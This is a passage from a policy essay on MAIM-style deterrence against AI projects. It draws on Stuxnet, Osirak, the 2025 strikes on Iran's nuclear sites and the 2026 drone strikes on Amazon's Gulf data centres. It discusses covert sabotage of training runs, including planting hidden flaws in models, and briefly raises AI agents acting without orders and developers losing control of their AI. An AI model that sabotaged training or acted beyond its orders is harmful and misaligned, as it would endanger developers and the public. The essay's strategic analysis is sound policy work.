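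Iran responded by spending more on cyber defence and attack, and in 2012, by Aanonsen's account, it deployed software that wiped computers' data. The best-known victim was Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. American officials also blamed Iran for disrupting the websites of American banks. These attacks killed nobody, but the oil company and the banks had nothing to do with enriching uranium. Spreading a conflict to unrelated targets is the top rung of the MAIM ladder. Iran's apparent reply is therefore hard to place on a ladder with a single scale, because it involved little violence but its choice of targets was severe.

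Stuxnet itself killed nobody, and Iran learned of it only after the damage was done. Iran was also much weaker than the two countries it suspected of the attack. Lindsay's 2013 article on Stuxnet concluded that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is intact, and that they slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones. Neither conclusion is very reassuring about the United States and China, which are closer to equals, especially if each believes that the other's project could make nuclear deterrence useless.

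Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that whether cyber operations cause escalation depends on the political situation. Sometimes they relieve pressure by giving a government an option short of force, as Stuxnet did for Bush and Obama. In other conditions they can trigger a conflict. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, warns that nobody has yet seen cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

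The peaceful record also reflects what governments have chosen to attempt. Healey, whom Aanonsen quotes, thinks cyber operations have looked minor "only because states haven't been willing to play for higher stakes". Aanonsen herself objects to strategists using Stuxnet to establish that such operations are a safe alternative to bombing. One case in which a weaker country held back is little evidence for a general rule, and an attack on what a government considers its only route to survival would have higher stakes than any operation in the record.

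### Cyberattacks as a separate category

The victims of a cyberattack may or may not want the same response as if a bomb had done the same harm. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020), a research centre at Stanford University, call this the debate between "effects-based" and "means-based" thresholds. The nuclear threat in the 2018 American posture review was effects-based, since it depended on how much damage a cyberattack did. If means matter, there may be a firebreak between cyberattacks and other kinds of attack, whatever the damage.

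Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider used survey experiments to test whether the means of an attack affects the American public's support for retaliation. According to Schneider's slides, published by the research firm NSI in 2018, the nine scenarios combined three means of attacking an American power plant (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Respondents said whether they would support retaliation, such as air strikes. Comparing a cyberattack that killed people with a conventional attack that killed people isolates the effect of the means. Kreps and Schneider reported in 2019 that Americans were markedly less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when the damage was the same.

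Vićić and colleagues cite a later study by Ryan Shandler and others (2022) that qualifies this finding. In that study, civilian support for retaliation depended on whether the cyberattack was lethal. The two results are compatible, since people may react less to a cyberattack than to a bomb and still react more strongly to a cyberattack that kills than to one that doesn't. If so, the firebreak would be weaker for lethal cyberattacks than for nonlethal ones.

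The experiments have other limits as evidence about AI. The target was a power plant, not a project that the government thinks will decide the country's future. The respondents were members of the public, whereas a handful of officials would decide how to answer the sabotage of a training run. The Hoover slides list as further evidence war games by Schneider and others, in which players at least make decisions as a government would. Respondents also knew from the scenarios that an attack had taken place and what kind it was, so the experiments compared software with weapons but didn't test whether people respond differently to secret and open attacks.

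### Sabotage that nobody notices

According to Vićić and colleagues' summary of Thomas Schelling, coercion requires the target to know that someone is harming it because of something it is doing, and that the harm will end if it stops. Sabotage that nobody notices meets neither condition. Announcing the sabotage would solve that problem, but the victim could then find and repair the weakness. Lindsay argued against Kello that most imagined cyber weapons are useless for communicating threats because they depend on secrecy.

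Vićić and colleagues propose that hidden sabotage might get around the difficulty by convincing the target that its own engineers are not good enough, so that it gives up. In their mathematical model, the target's project has a real chance *b* of success, and success is worth *V*. Continuing brings sanctions that cost *S*, so the target continues only if its estimate of the chance, multiplied by *V*, is greater than *S*. Sabotage makes a chance of *b* look like *b*/(1 + γ), where γ measures how strongly the sabotage distorts the evidence. The target cannot see the sabotage, but it may suspect it and raise its estimate to compensate.

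Suppose that *V* is 100, *S* is 30 and γ is 1, so that sabotage makes the project look half as promising as it is. If sabotage were impossible, the target would give up whenever its real chance of success was below 30 per cent. The model's formulas give these results when sabotage is possible:

| Target's suspicion of sabotage | Gives up, if sabotaged, when the real chance is below | Gives up, if left alone, when the real chance is below |
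|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% |

Sabotage works well against a target that hardly suspects it, but the saboteur gains nothing if the target is certain of it. Even then, the saboteur has to continue. If it stopped, the target would still blame its failures on sabotage and would press on even with a real chance of success as low as 15 per cent.

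The formulas probably overstate how effective sabotage is, because they don't account for bad results being a reason to suspect it. If every real chance of success were equally likely at the outset, a target that put the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent should raise it to about 18 per cent after seeing poor results. The 55 per cent in the first row would then fall to 51 per cent.

Vićić and colleagues suggest that self-doubt made Iran more willing to negotiate, and that this eventually led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. The timing only partly fits. Secret talks were developing by late 2010, but by then Iran had learned of the sabotage and no longer had to blame its engineers, and it didn't sign the agreement until five years later. They have better evidence on what happens after sabotage is exposed. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, Iran immediately accused Israel. After a blackout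 there in 2021, Iran's foreign minister promised more advanced centrifuges and said the attack would strengthen Iran's hand in talks. North Korea, whose missile tests the United States may or may not have sabotaged, reportedly ordered an investigation after a failed launch, and its leader continued to celebrate his missile scientists in public.

MAIM relies on open threats, so it would lose this advantage from the start. A developer that has heard the threats starts near the bottom of the table, inclined to blame disappointing results on a rival and carry on.

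### Warning a government in secret

The political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue instead that an act hidden from the public can still be visible to the rival's leaders. Intelligence agencies often detect operations that newspapers never report. By taking a costly and risky step in secret, a government can show that it is serious without creating public pressure on either side to escalate. During the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft, and Washington knew but kept quiet because neither government wanted a wider war.

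This theory is persuasive when the rival's leaders can see the act and guess who was behind it. Before 2010 Iran's leaders could do neither, so Stuxnet sent them no message. After its discovery, Iran's public statements fit the theory fairly well, with officials playing down the damage while privately knowing more. But Iran already knew what Washington wanted from years of sanctions and negotiations. The sabotage could reinforce that demand but could not have communicated it. A government that secretly damaged a rival's AI project today would be enforcing a red line it had never announced.

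Hendrycks and Khoja claim that sabotage can deter even if nobody can attribute it, and they are partly right. A company deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on a training run may care more about the chance of losing the run than about who would be responsible. Vićić and colleagues also cite a model by Michael Joseph in which a state with several possible attackers learns that attacks regularly follow certain behaviour, even without identifying any attacker.

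But that kind of learning takes repetition, and a developer may start only a few of its largest runs in a year and attempt an intelligence recursion only once. The rival also has to connect the attacks with the right activity. Attribution matters less for discouraging a project than for ending the attacks and settling the dispute, because a government that doesn't know who is sabotaging its laboratories doesn't know whom to negotiate with or whose promise to stop would be worth having. It may also punish the wrong country when the culprit was a third state, a criminal group or an AI agent acting without orders.

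### When a training run fails

Large training runs often break down. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. If the interruptions were independent, that total would often vary by 20 in either direction by chance. A saboteur who caused another 20 would be almost impossible to notice but would achieve almost nothing, because the developer restarts from a recent saved copy each time. To make a real difference, the saboteur would have to cause so many interruptions that engineers investigated, or let the run finish but make the resulting model worse, which the developer might well blame on its own design.

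Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that a cyber operation that gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two, and that secrecy makes all three harder to achieve. Stuxnet's planners had years and accepted slow, limited damage. A government that learned of an imminent recursion might have only weeks. It would want fast, decisive and secret results from an operation it had begun preparing long before, probably using the same access as its spies.

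An attacker gains less by damaging equipment when the developer has copies of its model. Iran had to build a new centrifuge for each one it lost, but a developer can store its model's weights at several sites. If it loses one data centre, it loses the chips there and any work done since the last copy, but keeps the model. Once training has finished, an attack on a single site may do little more than slow the model's use. Backups protect less against sabotage that nobody notices, because each new copy contains the same flaw, so secret interference could do more lasting harm than an explosion. Such sabotage is also risky because the developer may use the damaged model, whereas a broken centrifuge does nothing. The saboteur may have acted because it feared that the developer would lose control of its AI, and a hidden flaw could make that more likely.

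Accidents will cause trouble too, because they can be mistaken for sabotage. After the 2020 fire at Natanz, Israel's defence minister said that not everything that happens in Iran "is necessarily related to us". He would have said much the same if Israel had caused the fire, and if it hadn't, he had no way to prove it. If an American laboratory lost an important run to faulty hardware during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would be equally unable to prove its innocence, and its denial would count for little. American officials who had read about MAIM would already have sabotage in mind as an explanation.

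### The line between covert and overt

The line between secret and open attacks gets mixed results on Kahn's five questions. Convention supports it, since governments have often ignored covert operations they could have treated as acts of war. Emotion supports it in part, because people cannot be outraged by an attack they haven't heard of.

The line is unclear because secrecy has degrees: the victim may not know about the attack, may know about it but be unable to identify the attacker, or may know the attacker and say nothing. The degree can also change long after the attack ends. Stuxnet became public through a programming mistake and the curiosity of researchers in Belarus, without a decision by the American, Israeli or Iranian government. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* warns of a worse accident, in which malicious software spreads into systems connected with nuclear weapons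 and leads their owner to believe that its deterrent is under attack.

Keeping an attack covert also does not reliably limit its violence. Between 2010 and 2012, unidentified attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. Those covert killings were far more violent than an open cyberattack that shuts down a laboratory's computers. A rule against physical force, or against killing, would be easier to define and would rule out more of the harm. Stuxnet was secret, used software and killed nobody, so we cannot tell from it which of these limits restrained Iran. Iran also stayed out of war after the suspected physical sabotage at Natanz in 2020 and 2021, which suggests that the use of software was not the only reason for its restraint.

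Keeping an attack secret also requires the victim's cooperation. Iran's government owned Natanz and could decide what to say about it. Most American data centres belong to private companies, whose employees, customers and investors will ask why a model is late. Listed companies in the United States must normally disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. Sabotage might therefore become public even if the president wanted to overlook it.

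## Overt force: strikes on nuclear sites and Gulf data centres

A government that bombs a rival's project cannot hide its role, but it expects to do more damage, and sooner, than it could covertly. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In March 2026 Iran began hitting Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Of these attacks, only the Gulf strikes involved computers, but they least resembled an attempt to stop a project.

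| | Osirak, 1981 | Iran's nuclear sites, June 2025 | Amazon's Gulf data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop a reactor that Israel feared would supply a bomb | Disable uranium enrichment and, for Israel, weaken Iran's armed forces | Hurt the United States and its partners in a war already under way |
| Warning | None of the raid, after years of covert attacks | A deadline for talks, but no notice of the attack | None known before the first strikes; a public list of target companies weeks later |
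| Damage | Main reactor destroyed | Enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged, uranium stockpile unaccounted for | Three sites damaged on the first day and others later |
| Delay gained | Disputed: from none to 15 years | Disputed: from months to years | None established for any AI project |
| Retaliation | None against Israel at the time | Missiles at Israel, and a signalled strike on an American base | Not separable from the wider fighting |
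| Target's later effort | A larger, secret weapons programme | No sign of rebuilding, but no inspections either | Building continues, with plans to disperse |

### Osirak

Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. In 1975 France agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor instead, which was much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein still called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, and in December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build one.

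Israel tried milder measures before it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. It put diplomatic pressure on Iraq's suppliers, and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor cores before they were delivered. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq, according to the political scientist Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up. Iraq was fighting Iran and did not strike back.

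Among the raid's defenders, Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued more cautiously that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough that Saddam had no bomb when the 1991 Gulf War began, and that the sanctions and inspections after that war stopped him from ever getting one.

Whether Pollack is right depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter collected several estimates, and the last column of the table shows how long the reactor would have taken under each to make 5 kilograms, the minimum for a very sophisticated bomb.

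| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical, estimating that producing enough plutonium for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. But if the reactor had started up in 1982 and run undisturbed, even the CIA's rate would have given Iraq 5 kilograms by 1987, well before the Gulf War. So Pollack's argument can hold even with a fairly low estimate of the reactor's output, provided nobody would have noticed what Iraq was doing.

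Somebody probably would have noticed if Iraq had used the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, while French technicians on site filed daily reports. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off. Roger Richter, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), warned that Iraq could shut inspectors out, as it had for a few months in 1980. But some French technicians stayed on during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's argument is stronger, and it removes most of the case that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb for long.

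Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme but forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was badly run, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. She and Reiter disagree about what Iraq intended before the raid. He describes plans to make a weapon with plutonium from Osirak. Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, says that Iraq wanted the reactor for the know-how, which it would need if it later acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected.

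The slower route is the best evidence for the opposite view, because it means the raid delayed Iraq. An essay published by the History News Network concludes that the attack gave Israel more time without reducing Saddam's desire for the bomb. But Iraq ran out of time only because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. According to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, he might have got the bomb if he had waited a few more years to invade. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the war were surprised by how much they found. A government that plans a single strike can't count on a later war to end the rival's programme.

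### Iran, June 2025

*Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) cites Osirak as a warning against miscalculation. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, one day after a 60-day American deadline for a nuclear agreement had passed and with another round of talks due that weekend. On 19 June, the White House said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join the attack. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

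Early estimates of the damage conflicted. Trump said the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. A leaked preliminary report from the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had set Iran's programme back by a few months, while the director of the CIA said facilities would take years to rebuild. In early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the setback at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

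As with Stuxnet, some of these estimates measured different things. Rebuilding a large plant takes years, but starting a few groups of centrifuges in a tunnel may take months. Making a bomb from uranium that survived the attack could be faster still. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms at that level is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stockpile could supply about ten. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency could no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

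Iran retaliated more heavily against Israel than against the United States. It fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It fired 14 at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving notice. Air defences shot down nearly all of the 14, and nobody died. Iran said it had used as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs on its nuclear sites. Trump thanked Tehran for the warning and announced a ceasefire within hours.

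Iran used the number of missiles, the advance notice and the choice of a military target to show Washington that it regarded the exchange as finished. This is good evidence that two governments can stop escalating after a kinetic strike. But Iran was by far the weaker side, and the ceasefire lasted only eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later hit more nuclear sites.

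The bombing also disrupted IAEA monitoring. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that morning. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian website's text of the same IAEA report, describes how inspections declined. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for safety, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out how inspections could resume. By November the IAEA (2025) had inspected many of the sites that the attacks had spared. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day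 the agency's board passed a resolution against the country. Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, gave Iran's view that the attacks had caused the whole situation.

By November 2026 inspectors were visiting only the power station at Bushehr. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, Iran's deputy foreign minister said they would not return to the damaged sites until the war ended for good, and suggested that the requests for access were probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. This is partly a pretext, but the attackers would learn from an honest inspection report what to hit next. Washington meanwhile offered $20 million for information about the programme.

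Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. That supports those who think the strikes worked, at least so far. But the Belfer Center brief warned in 2011 that attacking a country as advanced as Iran might speed up its pursuit of a bomb, and might also push the work underground and leave outsiders falsely reassured. The lack of visible repairs at the damaged sites doesn't rule out secret work elsewhere.

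Both nuclear cases suggest a problem for a ladder that starts with monitoring: strikes can reduce what outsiders know. Iraq had French technicians inside its reactor, and Iran had inspectors at its enrichment plants. After the strikes, outsiders knew less about either programme, just when they had to decide whether to strike again.

### The Gulf data centres, 2026

Iran first attacked Amazon the day after the war began, and more attacks followed. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, reported after the first attack that "objects" had hit one of its sites at about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time, creating sparks and fire. Amazon did not confirm until 3 March that drones had "directly struck" two facilities, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE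 and Bahrain* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Weapon | Place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones | Two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and one in Bahrain damaged by a near miss | Fire, structural damage, power cuts, and water damage from fire suppression |
| 24 March | Drones | Bahrain | Cloud services disrupted again |
| 1 April | Unconfirmed | Bahrain | Fire at an AWS-linked facility |
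| 21 July (announced) | Cruise missiles, according to Iran | Bahrain | Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure |

The dates of the two spring incidents in Bahrain come from Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, which cites the *Financial Times* for the second. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) confirms that the war damaged a second AWS site in Bahrain in April. The evidence for the July strike is mainly an announcement by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, reported in Al Bawaba's *Iran claims destroying Amazon facility in Bahrain* (2026) and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

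AWS divides each region into zones, groups of data centres with their own power and network, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. On 1 March the UAE region lost two of its three zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large Emirati banks, two payments firms and the delivery company Careem reported disruption. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

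Amazon struggled to repair its damaged Gulf data centres. At the end of April, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reported that 37 services were still listed as disrupted in the UAE. In September Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Amazon had no way left to recover data that customers in Bahrain had not already moved elsewhere.

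Iran gave several reasons for the strikes. The Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site in March because AWS ran computing for the American military there. AWS declined to comment, and an Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that classified work stays in US facilities, although some contractors' data might have been affected. *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) reports that Iran presented the July strike as retaliation for American attacks on civilian infrastructure at Darkhovin, the site of a planned nuclear power station. Iranian sources quoted in Newsmax's *Iran Hits Amazon's Gulf Data Centers, Targeting US Tech* (2026) described a broader campaign against US-linked technology.

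None of these reasons involves stopping an AI project. The strikes were part of a wider war. Iran was also hitting airports, ports and residential areas in the same days, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports power, connectivity issues in Bahrain, UAE amid Iran strikes* (2026), and the data centres it damaged supported banks and delivery apps. No available evidence shows that Iran was trying to interrupt a training run or delay superintelligence.

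Iran's later threats did single out AI. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 possible corporate targets, including American technology companies and G42, the Emirati firm leading construction of a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments in the region to give no money, land or energy to "any AI or data company aiding invasions or killing children". He objected that the companies were helping Iran's enemies fight, and did not mention how capable their models might become.

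Accounts conflict on how the strikes affected AI construction. ABNA, an Iranian news agency, claims in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* that OpenAI's project on the Abu Dhabi campus has stopped completely. EnterpriseAM reports that the first phase is still under construction and due to supply its first 200 megawatts before the end of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a republished *Wall Street Journal* story, adds that OpenAI had not signed its lease. The campus is therefore probably going ahead, with some doubt about its main tenant.

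### Why a data centre is harder to attack well

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by EnterpriseAM, calls data centres "soft targets" because they are large, easy to find on Google Maps and hard to protect from drones. Their guards and fences are there to stop intruders. The Gulf strikes support the MAIM thesis's claim that a state could reach and damage such buildings, but damaging a data centre doesn't necessarily stop the work its owner uses it for.

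According to Centrum.cz, the drones that hit the UAE put AWS equipment out of action for many months, but Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully back. Customers with no copies of their data elsewhere lost it permanently. The harm to each customer depended on how well it had prepared, and an AI developer worried about sabotage would presumably prepare well.

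A large training run is harder to move than a delivery app because it needs many closely connected chips in one place. Suppose a run on 100,000 chips has 60 days left when a missile destroys the building. If the developer restarts from a saved copy on 50,000 similar chips elsewhere, the remaining training takes 120 days, and the attack has gained the rival about two months. If the developer can instead take 100,000 chips away from paying customers, the delay is only the time needed to switch.

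An attacker could target a country's computing power as a whole. ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, so removing half would mean destroying 14 sites of 100,000 each. China also rents more than a third of that computing power abroad, so some missiles would have to land in other countries. Strikes on this scale would amount to war, and the attacker could no longer present them as a warning.

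Civilian and military work also share machines. Osirak served one research programme and had not yet started up, whereas bombing a commercial data centre might interrupt a dangerous experiment, a hospital's records and a bank's payments at once. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, argues that a data centre serving both the economy and the military loses its protection as a civilian site. The law of war partly supports this, since a building that makes an effective contribution to military action can be a lawful target in wartime. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and shared use increases that harm.

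The countries with the leading AI projects, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Iran did not. According to the Belfer Center brief, states have attacked enemies suspected of starting towards a bomb rather than those close to getting one. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1964, but President Johnson decided against it even though China had not yet tested a weapon. Iran has struck an American company, Amazon, but the buildings it hit were in the UAE and Bahrain, which have no nuclear weapons, so those strikes are not a precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed country.

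States that own vulnerable data centres have already begun to adapt. The UAE is considering replacing its planned 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of sites across the country, and both G42 and the Saudi company Humain say they will harden their infrastructure. Options for hardening range from nets and jammers to missile defences or underground halls. These cost money that a developer would rather spend on chips, as Hendrycks and Khoja predicted. Dispersal also makes a project harder to monitor, so if the owners of frontier projects respond in the same way, the next attacker will know less about its targets and have to hit more of them.

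### Imminent attacks and distant dangers

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, but preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also act when an attack is imminent. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 for supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Strategists call an attack pre-emptive if it roughly meets this standard. A preventive attack is aimed at a danger that might arise years later, and most lawyers consider it illegal.

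Israel said it had bombed the Osirak reactor in self-defence, partly because an attack after the reactor started would have spread radioactive material. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. American policy had shifted by 2002, when the Bush administration argued for using force against emerging weapons programmes before a threat had fully formed. Reiter notes that confidence in such limited strikes rested largely on the supposed success of the Osirak raid.

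In 2025 Israel and the United States again claimed self-defence for their strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, maintained that any armed attack on nuclear facilities used for peaceful purposes breaches the principles of the UN Charter, according to the text published by Tabnak. The United States could veto any Security Council resolution condemning the strikes.

Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree about where a superintelligence project falls on this scale. Hendrycks and Khoja regard disabling one as self-defence. Their case is strongest if a recursion could make a rival unbeatable before it attacked, because a state that waited for an armed attack would then be unable to defend itself. Some lawyers interpret "imminent" to include the last chance to prevent an attack. Rehman and his RAND colleagues regard disabling a project as attacking a competitor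 over something it may never do.

Under the ordinary legal test, the critics are right about nearly every project a government might want to stop. Building an AI model is lawful, and having a powerful capability isn't the same as preparing to use it. The Osirak reactor belonged to Iraq, which was at war with a neighbour and whose leader had spoken publicly of an Arab atomic weapon, and the Security Council still condemned the attack. The fear that a developer will lose control of its AI is an even weaker legal basis for a strike, because self-defence is a response to an attack, not to an accident. The Council could authorise force against such a danger, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution aimed at themselves.

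A strike over chips or large data centres, the red lines that are easiest to monitor, would be clearly preventive and therefore hard to justify in law. Recursive self-improvement already under way comes closer to an imminent threat, but only if the attacker can also show that the rival intends to use the resulting system against it.

### Did the Gulf strikes weaken the kinetic line?

The kinetic line separates physical attacks on AI infrastructure from all lesser measures. It does very well on Kahn's fifth question, ease of definition, because "No weapons against data centres" is short and both sides would understand it the same way. The line is also low on the scale of violence, below general war and the use of nuclear weapons.

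The line between covert and overt force is slightly blurred. Amazon's first statement on the March strikes mentioned only "objects", and a state could plant a bomb or start a fire and deny it, as someone may have done at Natanz. But Iran claimed the strikes within days, and a government that hits a guarded building with missiles can hardly expect to stay anonymous.

The convention against striking these sites has weakened. It was already weak for nuclear sites, and it weakened further when attackers hit Iran's facilities in two successive years. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike on 17 May 2026 damaged an electrical installation at Barakah, the UAE's nuclear power station. Large cloud data centres had not been attacked before March 2026, but they have been attacked repeatedly since then. Kahn expected the second or third violation of a convention to damage it more than the first.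 Iranian media already present the data centre strikes as a doctrine that makes digital infrastructure a legitimate target.

The emotional barrier was also low. Governments and companies treated the damage mostly as a business risk. Insurance became more expensive and some boards grew cautious, but investment continued. In July the Trump administration made it easier for the UAE to get advanced chips, and in September Microsoft announced that its investment in Gulf technology would exceed $10 billion by 2030. People who lost access to their bank accounts were inconvenienced, but probably few were horrified. A strike that killed hundreds of researchers would surely provoke a different reaction, but more because of the deaths than because of the kind of building hit.

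The Gulf strikes therefore weakened a rule against attacking data centres during a war. We can infer much less from them about a peacetime strike on American or Chinese soil. Fear of retaliation by a nuclear power is mostly what deters such a strike, and the burning of a few buildings in Bahrain has not changed that. The precedent may matter more if the United States and China are ever at war over something else. Commanders could then cite it to justify striking AI data centres as useful military targets, without having to argue that superintelligence is a threat.

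## Escalation dominance: American plans and exercises for a rival near AGI

Iran had good reason to limit its retaliation in June 2025 because it was so much weaker than the United States, but China would have other choices. Whether either the United States or China could force the other to give up an AI project depends on whether it has what Kahn called escalation dominance. The proposal that drew the most attention to this problem came in August 2026 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its author, Jacob Stokes, had advised then-Vice President Joe Biden on national security.

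### What Stokes proposed

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One is on the cusp of it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

A government would think hardest about intervening when its rival was about to get AGI or had just got it. Stokes warns that if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight, the phases may blur, leaving neither government sure which one it is in.

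He lists several options for the country that is behind. It could steal or reverse engineer the leader's technology, or sabotage the leader's systems through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). It could also destroy data centres with missiles and bombs, perhaps before the leader reached AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while kinetic attacks would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate.

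According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he ranks cyberattacks lower because governments already treat them to some extent as normal practice below the level of war. Bombing would cross a threshold that the two countries have not crossed. (American aircraft hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but Washington called that a mistake.) The cyberattacks that governments have tolerated so far, including Stuxnet, involved lower stakes.

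Unlike the other options, theft leaves the rival's project running. If it works, both countries have AGI. A government that fears domination may tolerate that, but it doesn't help one that fears AI escaping its developers' control. Stokes thinks China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify American theft, but concedes that American intelligence agencies have not for decades been organised to collect technological secrets.

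Stokes does not believe that AGI would automatically make its owner dominant, because the owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the central aim of Chinese AI developers, and may never be. Both judgements weaken the case for an early strike. If AGI brings power slowly, the country that is behind has time to copy it, defend itself or negotiate, and a war to prevent it would do great damage to avoid an uncertain loss.

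His recommendation was in fact narrower than the headlines. He wants the United States to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene, to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and to keep a diplomatic channel open to China. At an online event in September he said that agencies such as the Defense Department should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The White House had already tried something similar. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, ran a planning exercise on a US-Chinese AI race that considered everything from trade wars to real wars and the arrival of AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*

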